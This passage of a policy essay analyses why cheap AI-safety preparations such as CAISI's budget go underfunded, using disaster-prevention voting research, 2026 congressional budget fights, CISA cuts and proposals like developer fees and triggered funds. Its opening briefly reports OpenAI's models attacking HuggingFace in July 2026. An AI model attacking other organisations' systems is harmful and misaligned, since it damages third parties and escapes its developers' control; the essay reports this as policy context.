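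The AI incidents of 2026 have had a similar effect so far. After OpenAI's models attacked HuggingFace in July, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, called for a committee vote on the FRONTIER Act in September and wanted to add language on containing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The bill was still in committee in December.

### What voters say when someone asks them

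The county voting data don't show what people wanted. Voters can't reward spending they don't know about, and flood barriers get less news coverage than rescue helicopters. Other studies have confirmed that relief wins votes, but most of them did not measure prevention.

For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023, using quotas and weights to make an online sample resemble the population. In 2021, 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20 percent wanted the reverse. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also put prevention first. Support for more prevention spending fell by 6.6 points between the surveys, as COVID-19 became less prominent, but people still strongly preferred prevention to relief.

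The researchers also asked people to imagine a governor running for re-election. In one version, the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention. In another, the governor had left prevention spending unchanged to avoid those tax rises and cuts. Other versions replaced prevention with relief. Extra spending on prevention raised the governor's support about 3.3 times as much as extra spending on relief. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

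Actual votes give some support to these answers. Gilens and colleagues found 11 state referendums since 1990 that legislatures had called solely to fund preparation for natural disasters. Voters approved 82 percent of them, compared with 75 percent of all such referendums. With only 11 cases, one more defeat would have erased the difference.

Earlier surveys also found public support for preparation, according to Gilens and colleagues. When researchers asked Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparation and relief, the typical person gave 48 percent to preparation. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor told people what their state spent on each, and on average people wanted it to spend about six times as much on both. State legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*,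 a summary of that work, suggests that legislators could improve their chances of re-election by acting on this support.

The survey results and the county results can both be right. Respondents learned exactly what the imaginary governor had done, whereas real voters rarely hear about a president's flood grants. The survey may also have made prevention look more appealing by defining it as spending "ahead to prevent a future disaster". It didn't mention that the disaster might never come or that the spending might fail, which are the main doubts about preparing for AI.

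Disaster surveys are only indirect evidence about AI. Most people know what a flood is and roughly what a levee does, but few could say what CAISI does. A pollster would have to explain CAISI first, and the explanation could influence people's answers.

Specialists are easier to consult, and they seem to support low-cost preparations. All five published lists of preparations recommend evaluation capacity. In a survey on AI security by Gekker and colleagues, specialists favoured inexpensive steps such as shared tools and plans for responding to break-ins. But these groups are small and many of their members think alike, so they may be more enthusiastic than experts in general.

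### How a popular measure can lose votes

Wide support for a policy can have little political effect if few supporters would change their vote over it. Suppose 70 percent of voters want more money for AI testing, but only one in a hundred of them would change their vote over it. Another 20 percent oppose the spending, and one in twenty of them would change their vote. A politician who funds the testing gains the votes of 0.7 percent of the electorate and loses those of 1 percent, even though supporters outnumber opponents by more than three to one.

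Public opinion about AI moves politicians when people feel the effects close to home. Fourteen states, for example, are considering moratoria on data centres amid local opposition. People who live near a data centre will turn up at a meeting, but there is less public pressure for good safety tests because the people who would benefit can't tell that they are the ones being protected.

Voters' distrust of politicians can also discourage spending on prevention. Gailmard and Patty's *Preventing Prevention* (2019) presents a mathematical model in which voters do not know politicians' motives. The voters are fully rational and certain that politicians spend too little on preventing disasters, yet they re-elect those politicians at very high rates.

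An example with invented numbers shows how suspicion can have this effect. Suppose 80 percent of politicians are honest and 20 percent would profit from the building contracts. Honest politicians propose a large flood programme only when they think it is needed, which is 30 percent of the time, and the others always propose one. If a politician proposes a large programme, the chance that he or she is dishonest rises from 20 percent to about 45 percent. Voters who can't judge the programme itself may then prefer a challenger. An honest politician who expects this will propose less than the country needs.

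Gilens and colleagues found little sign that such distrust decides people's general views, since respondents did not find the risk of misspent money a very persuasive reason to prefer relief. But the survey did not ask whether a particular politician had a hidden motive. People often make that accusation in AI policy. When David Sacks called Amodei's plan for binding rules "regulatory capture", he was questioning its supporters' motives, and a voter who could not assess the plan might find that convincing.

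### The $20 million bill

Voters had no direct say in CAISI's budget. Congress handles federal money in two steps. An authorising law sets up a programme and states how much Congress may later provide for it. An appropriation then provides the money, usually for one year. Congress sometimes funds a programme that has no authorising law of its own, as it has done with CAISI, which leaves the centre with funding but no legal protection.

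On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would give CAISI such a law. The bill, by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called this figure "insufficient" and proposed raising it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. He said that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed, and that the answer would be clearer when the bill was ready for the full House. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to remove a limit on how many top technical experts the centre could hire.

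Roll Call reports that the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure but did not want to "undermine future progress on the bill". He may have expected opponents outside the committee. The senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for the $100 million.

The administration did not defend the lower sum either. At a House hearing in July, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Obernolte cited the attack on HuggingFace, which OpenAI had disclosed that week, as evidence that CAISI's work was urgent. He still thought CAISI would need close to $100 million a year.

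Little had come of this agreement by early December. None of the eleven AI bills that House committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. On 12 November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its spending bill for the Commerce Department and several other agencies. The bill's summary gives no figure for CAISI. The Senate version provides $81.1 billion in total, while the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* provides $77.3 billion, $670 million less than in 2026.

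Obernolte's $100 million would be about 0.13 percent of the House total. But the total is fixed, so any increase for CAISI has to come from something else in the bill, which also pays for the FBI, NASA and weather forecasting. Those agencies have contractors, employees and users across the country who would complain about a cut. CAISI has a few dozen staff, and the public sees little of its work.

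This supports the explanation that CAISI lacks a constituency, because everyone on record wanted more money and nobody suffered politically for failing to provide it. The uncertainty about cost mattered too, though not quite as the sixth explanation predicts. Obernolte asked for five times as much when he looked at the cost, rather than losing interest, and then the lack of an exact figure gave him a reason to wait. The published estimates of $59 million and $84 million could have supported a compromise. Setting an authorisation too high does not spend any money, because it is only a ceiling.

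Hiring is difficult, but that explains less of CAISI's small size than its budget does. Kratsios told the hearing that specialists in testing AI could easily earn more at private companies, and suggested recruiting them for temporary "tours of duty". Britain's AISI competes with the same companies but has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. Pay limits affect what CAISI can do with its budget, but at about $350,000 per employee, $10 million would support only about 29 people even if hiring were easy.

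### Money for other parts of AI policy

The government has found much larger sums for related work, so a general shortage of money can't be the main reason these preparations go unfunded. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that the government made the pledge as Kratsios told lawmakers that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. The $5 billion would fund CAISI for 50 years at Obernolte's higher figure.

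Congress has increased funding for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls on AI chips. The bureau received $235 million for 2026, an increase of 25 percent, according to ARI, an advocacy group for AI safeguards. The Senate Appropriations Committee has proposed giving it $414.2 million for 2027. If the two figures cover the same accounts, the proposed increase is larger than the $100 million Obernolte wanted for CAISI.

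The Bureau is a much older agency with powers set out in law, and its work has a visible opponent. The Senate committee says the money will protect advanced technology from "foreign adversaries". Press reports had also linked chip smuggling to the Bureau's lack of funds, so members of Congress could point to a failure that money might correct. Healy and Malhotra mention a similar exception to their findings. After the September 2001 attacks, the government spent heavily on airport security, which every passenger sees.

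CAISI may benefit from this pattern, since its instructions include testing Chinese models. But if it wins funding by stressing China, it will have a reason to spend more time on Chinese models and less on American ones, which were behind the most serious incidents of 2026.

### The cuts to CISA

CISA's legal foundation and thousands of employees did not protect it. President Trump signed the law creating the agency in 2018. In November 2020 he dismissed its director, Chris Krebs, after Krebs publicly vouched for the security of the presidential election that Trump had lost.

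By May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025 through buyouts and budget cuts, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*. The president's budget for the following year proposed cutting up to $707 million more and as many as 766 jobs. CISA also had no chief AI officer after the last one left in 2025. An industry source told Axios that the cuts and the uncertainty about CISA's future had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat information with.

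A person familiar with Trump's thinking told Axios that Trump associates CISA with Krebs's statement about the election, not with protecting power plants or telephone networks. This is one anonymous account, and some experts had doubted before the cuts that CISA protected vital infrastructure effectively. But if poor performance had been the reason for the cuts, the administration would probably have moved the work elsewhere before cutting the staff. It was still deciding who should do what when Claude Mythos Preview appeared. CISA has since told employees that it plans to hire more than 300 people for its most important jobs.

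A dispute about an election thus weakened the agency that was supposed to help utilities and banks defend themselves against AI-assisted attacks. Politics has disrupted CAISI less. The Trump administration kept the Biden-era institute under a new name, though one director lost his job partly because of hostility to Anthropic.

Partisanship does little to explain how Congress votes on AI preparations, but it better explains what the executive branch does with them. The Science Committee was unanimous on CAISI, and the Chip Security Act has sponsors from both parties. The danger comes from a president or senior official who turns against an agency. Cheap measures are especially vulnerable because they have few defenders.

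### Benefits that go to someone else

Mengesha argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI companies and governments invest too little in coping with failures because the benefits are spread across society, while the burden falls on those who have to slow down or keep staff on standby. A company earns more by reaching the market first than by helping everyone recover from an accident. It may also prefer not to say in advance what it would do in a crisis, because a vague plan leaves it freer to bargain with regulators and competitors.

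Uncertainty makes the funding problem worse. Mengesha cites experiments on climate change in which players contribute to a common fund to avoid a disaster. When players don't know how much is needed or how bad the disaster will be, contributions collapse, even among those who would prefer to cooperate, because each expects the others to give too little and sees no point in contributing alone. Mengesha applies this to AI by analogy and offers no data on AI companies' spending.

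Britain's spending on AISI is hard to reconcile with a strong version of this argument. Most of the models AISI tests are American, and when a developer fixes a weakness AISI has found, users everywhere benefit. Britain spends several times as much on this work as the United States, though a country that cared only about its own share of the benefit would have left it to the Americans. Britain probably does so because testing also brings benefits it can keep, such as early access to new models, skilled staff and influence over American companies it doesn't regulate.

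British politics made the funding easier to sustain. The government normally has a majority in the House of Commons, so Parliament rarely changes a budget that ministers have agreed. Ministers could plan the institute's budget several years ahead without having to persuade legislators each year to fund a small testing body. The Labour government that took office in 2024 also kept the institute, which the Conservatives had founded.

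The American states of California, New York and Illinois took a cheaper route by passing laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents. Developers do most of the work, so legislators did not have to find much money. The laws passed even though the costs fall on a few rich companies with good lobbyists, perhaps because reporting is a light burden for companies of that size. California's governor had earlier vetoed SB 1047, which would have demanded more of them.

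These cases suggest that governments can overcome the obstacle of diffuse benefits if a measure also benefits the people who pay for it, or if it costs the budget almost nothing. Compute tracking and incident recording can meet one of those conditions. Weight security is harder because the developer pays for it, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on others.

### Private money

Some AI companies have supported public spending on AI safety. In 2025, ARI organised a letter asking Congress to give NIST more money, and some of these companies signed it alongside advocacy groups and universities. Congress later raised NIST's budget for 2026 from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion and set aside up to $55 million of it for research and measurement of AI. The letter was only one of many possible influences.

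An AI company can have good and bad reasons to want a well-funded government testing body. Reliable tests reassure its customers and show which competitors are careless. A testing body that depends on the company's goodwill for access to its models may also be less demanding than a regulator. Either reason would lead the company to sign a letter supporting the funding, so its signature doesn't reveal its motives.

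Companies can also pay for preparation themselves. Anthropic promised selected partners $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, ten times CAISI's yearly budget. But Anthropic chose the recipients, and CISA was not among the first. The company did not have to weigh a water utility's needs against those of a large software firm, while a public agency would at least have had to defend its choice.

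Smaller private efforts also have conflicts of interest. The team behind the AI Incident Database hopes for sponsorship from firms that sell risk and compliance services, and some of the researchers who ranked AI security measures work for a company that sells security testing. Foundation donations avoid the most direct conflicts, and the Institute for Progress expects philanthropists to fund much of the early research on checking what AI chips are doing. But donors choose their priorities and can withdraw at any time. Some donors also made their money in AI or hold shares in AI companies, so an evaluator that accepts their money needs to disclose it.

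Private money suits work that anyone can inspect, such as collecting incidents or building prototypes. It is a poor substitute for staff with security clearances or for an agency that has to warn every power company in the country. Relying on it also makes the funding gap look less urgent to Congress.

### Changing the incentives

If the main problem is that nobody suffers politically for neglecting a small agency, the most useful remedy is to stop its budget from depending on a new decision every year. Congress could fund CAISI for several years at once, which would let the centre hire people for longer than a year at a time and sign contracts for computing in advance. IFP's full proposal would cost $420 million over five years. A hostile president could still replace the centre's director or change its instructions. Obernolte's bill would help by putting the centre and its duties into law,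 but CISA's experience shows that a law is only a partial defence.

If fees on developers funded AI testing, it wouldn't have to compete with NASA and the FBI for federal money. The US Food and Drug Administration has charged drug companies to review their medicines since 1992. Fees totaling $84 million would equal about 0.03 percent of what Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft together were expected to invest in AI in 2025. They would also put the cost on the companies whose products create the need for testing. But an agency may come to treat the companies that fund it as customers. Congress could reduce this risk by setting the fee in law and making it due whatever the tests find, so that a company can't threaten to withhold payment.

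A government can also agree in advance to spend more when a particular danger appears. An ordinary budget can quickly go out of date, as the president's 2027 request for CAISI did when Mythos Preview appeared. A standing fund could release money automatically when, for example, a model completes a simulated attack that no earlier model could finish. Mengesha similarly proposes that companies and agencies file plans stating what they would do, and with what resources, if a given scenario occurred. Some would post a bond and lose it if they failed to act.

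Triggers of this kind work for computing time and outside contractors, which money can buy quickly. They are much less useful for trained staff or secure buildings, which take years to acquire, because the trigger may come only months before the danger. A sensible budget would pay for the core team every year and use the trigger for extra capacity. Someone would also have to keep the threshold current and prevent developers and ministries from avoiding it by changing the test.

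Making the work visible may be cheaper than any of these. In the late 1990s Project Impact, a programme run by the US disaster agency FEMA, gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and officials in deciding how to prepare. Healy and Malhotra found that the president's party did 1.9 percentage points better in those counties than elsewhere between 1996 and 2000. FEMA did not choose the communities at random, so something else may have caused the difference. The next administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The programme was later credited with limiting the earthquake's damage.

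In June 2026, CAISI was ordered to stop publishing its assessments of AI models, which were the main work that businesses, journalists and members of Congress could see. If the order stays in force, the centre's supporters will have less of its work to show when they next ask for money.
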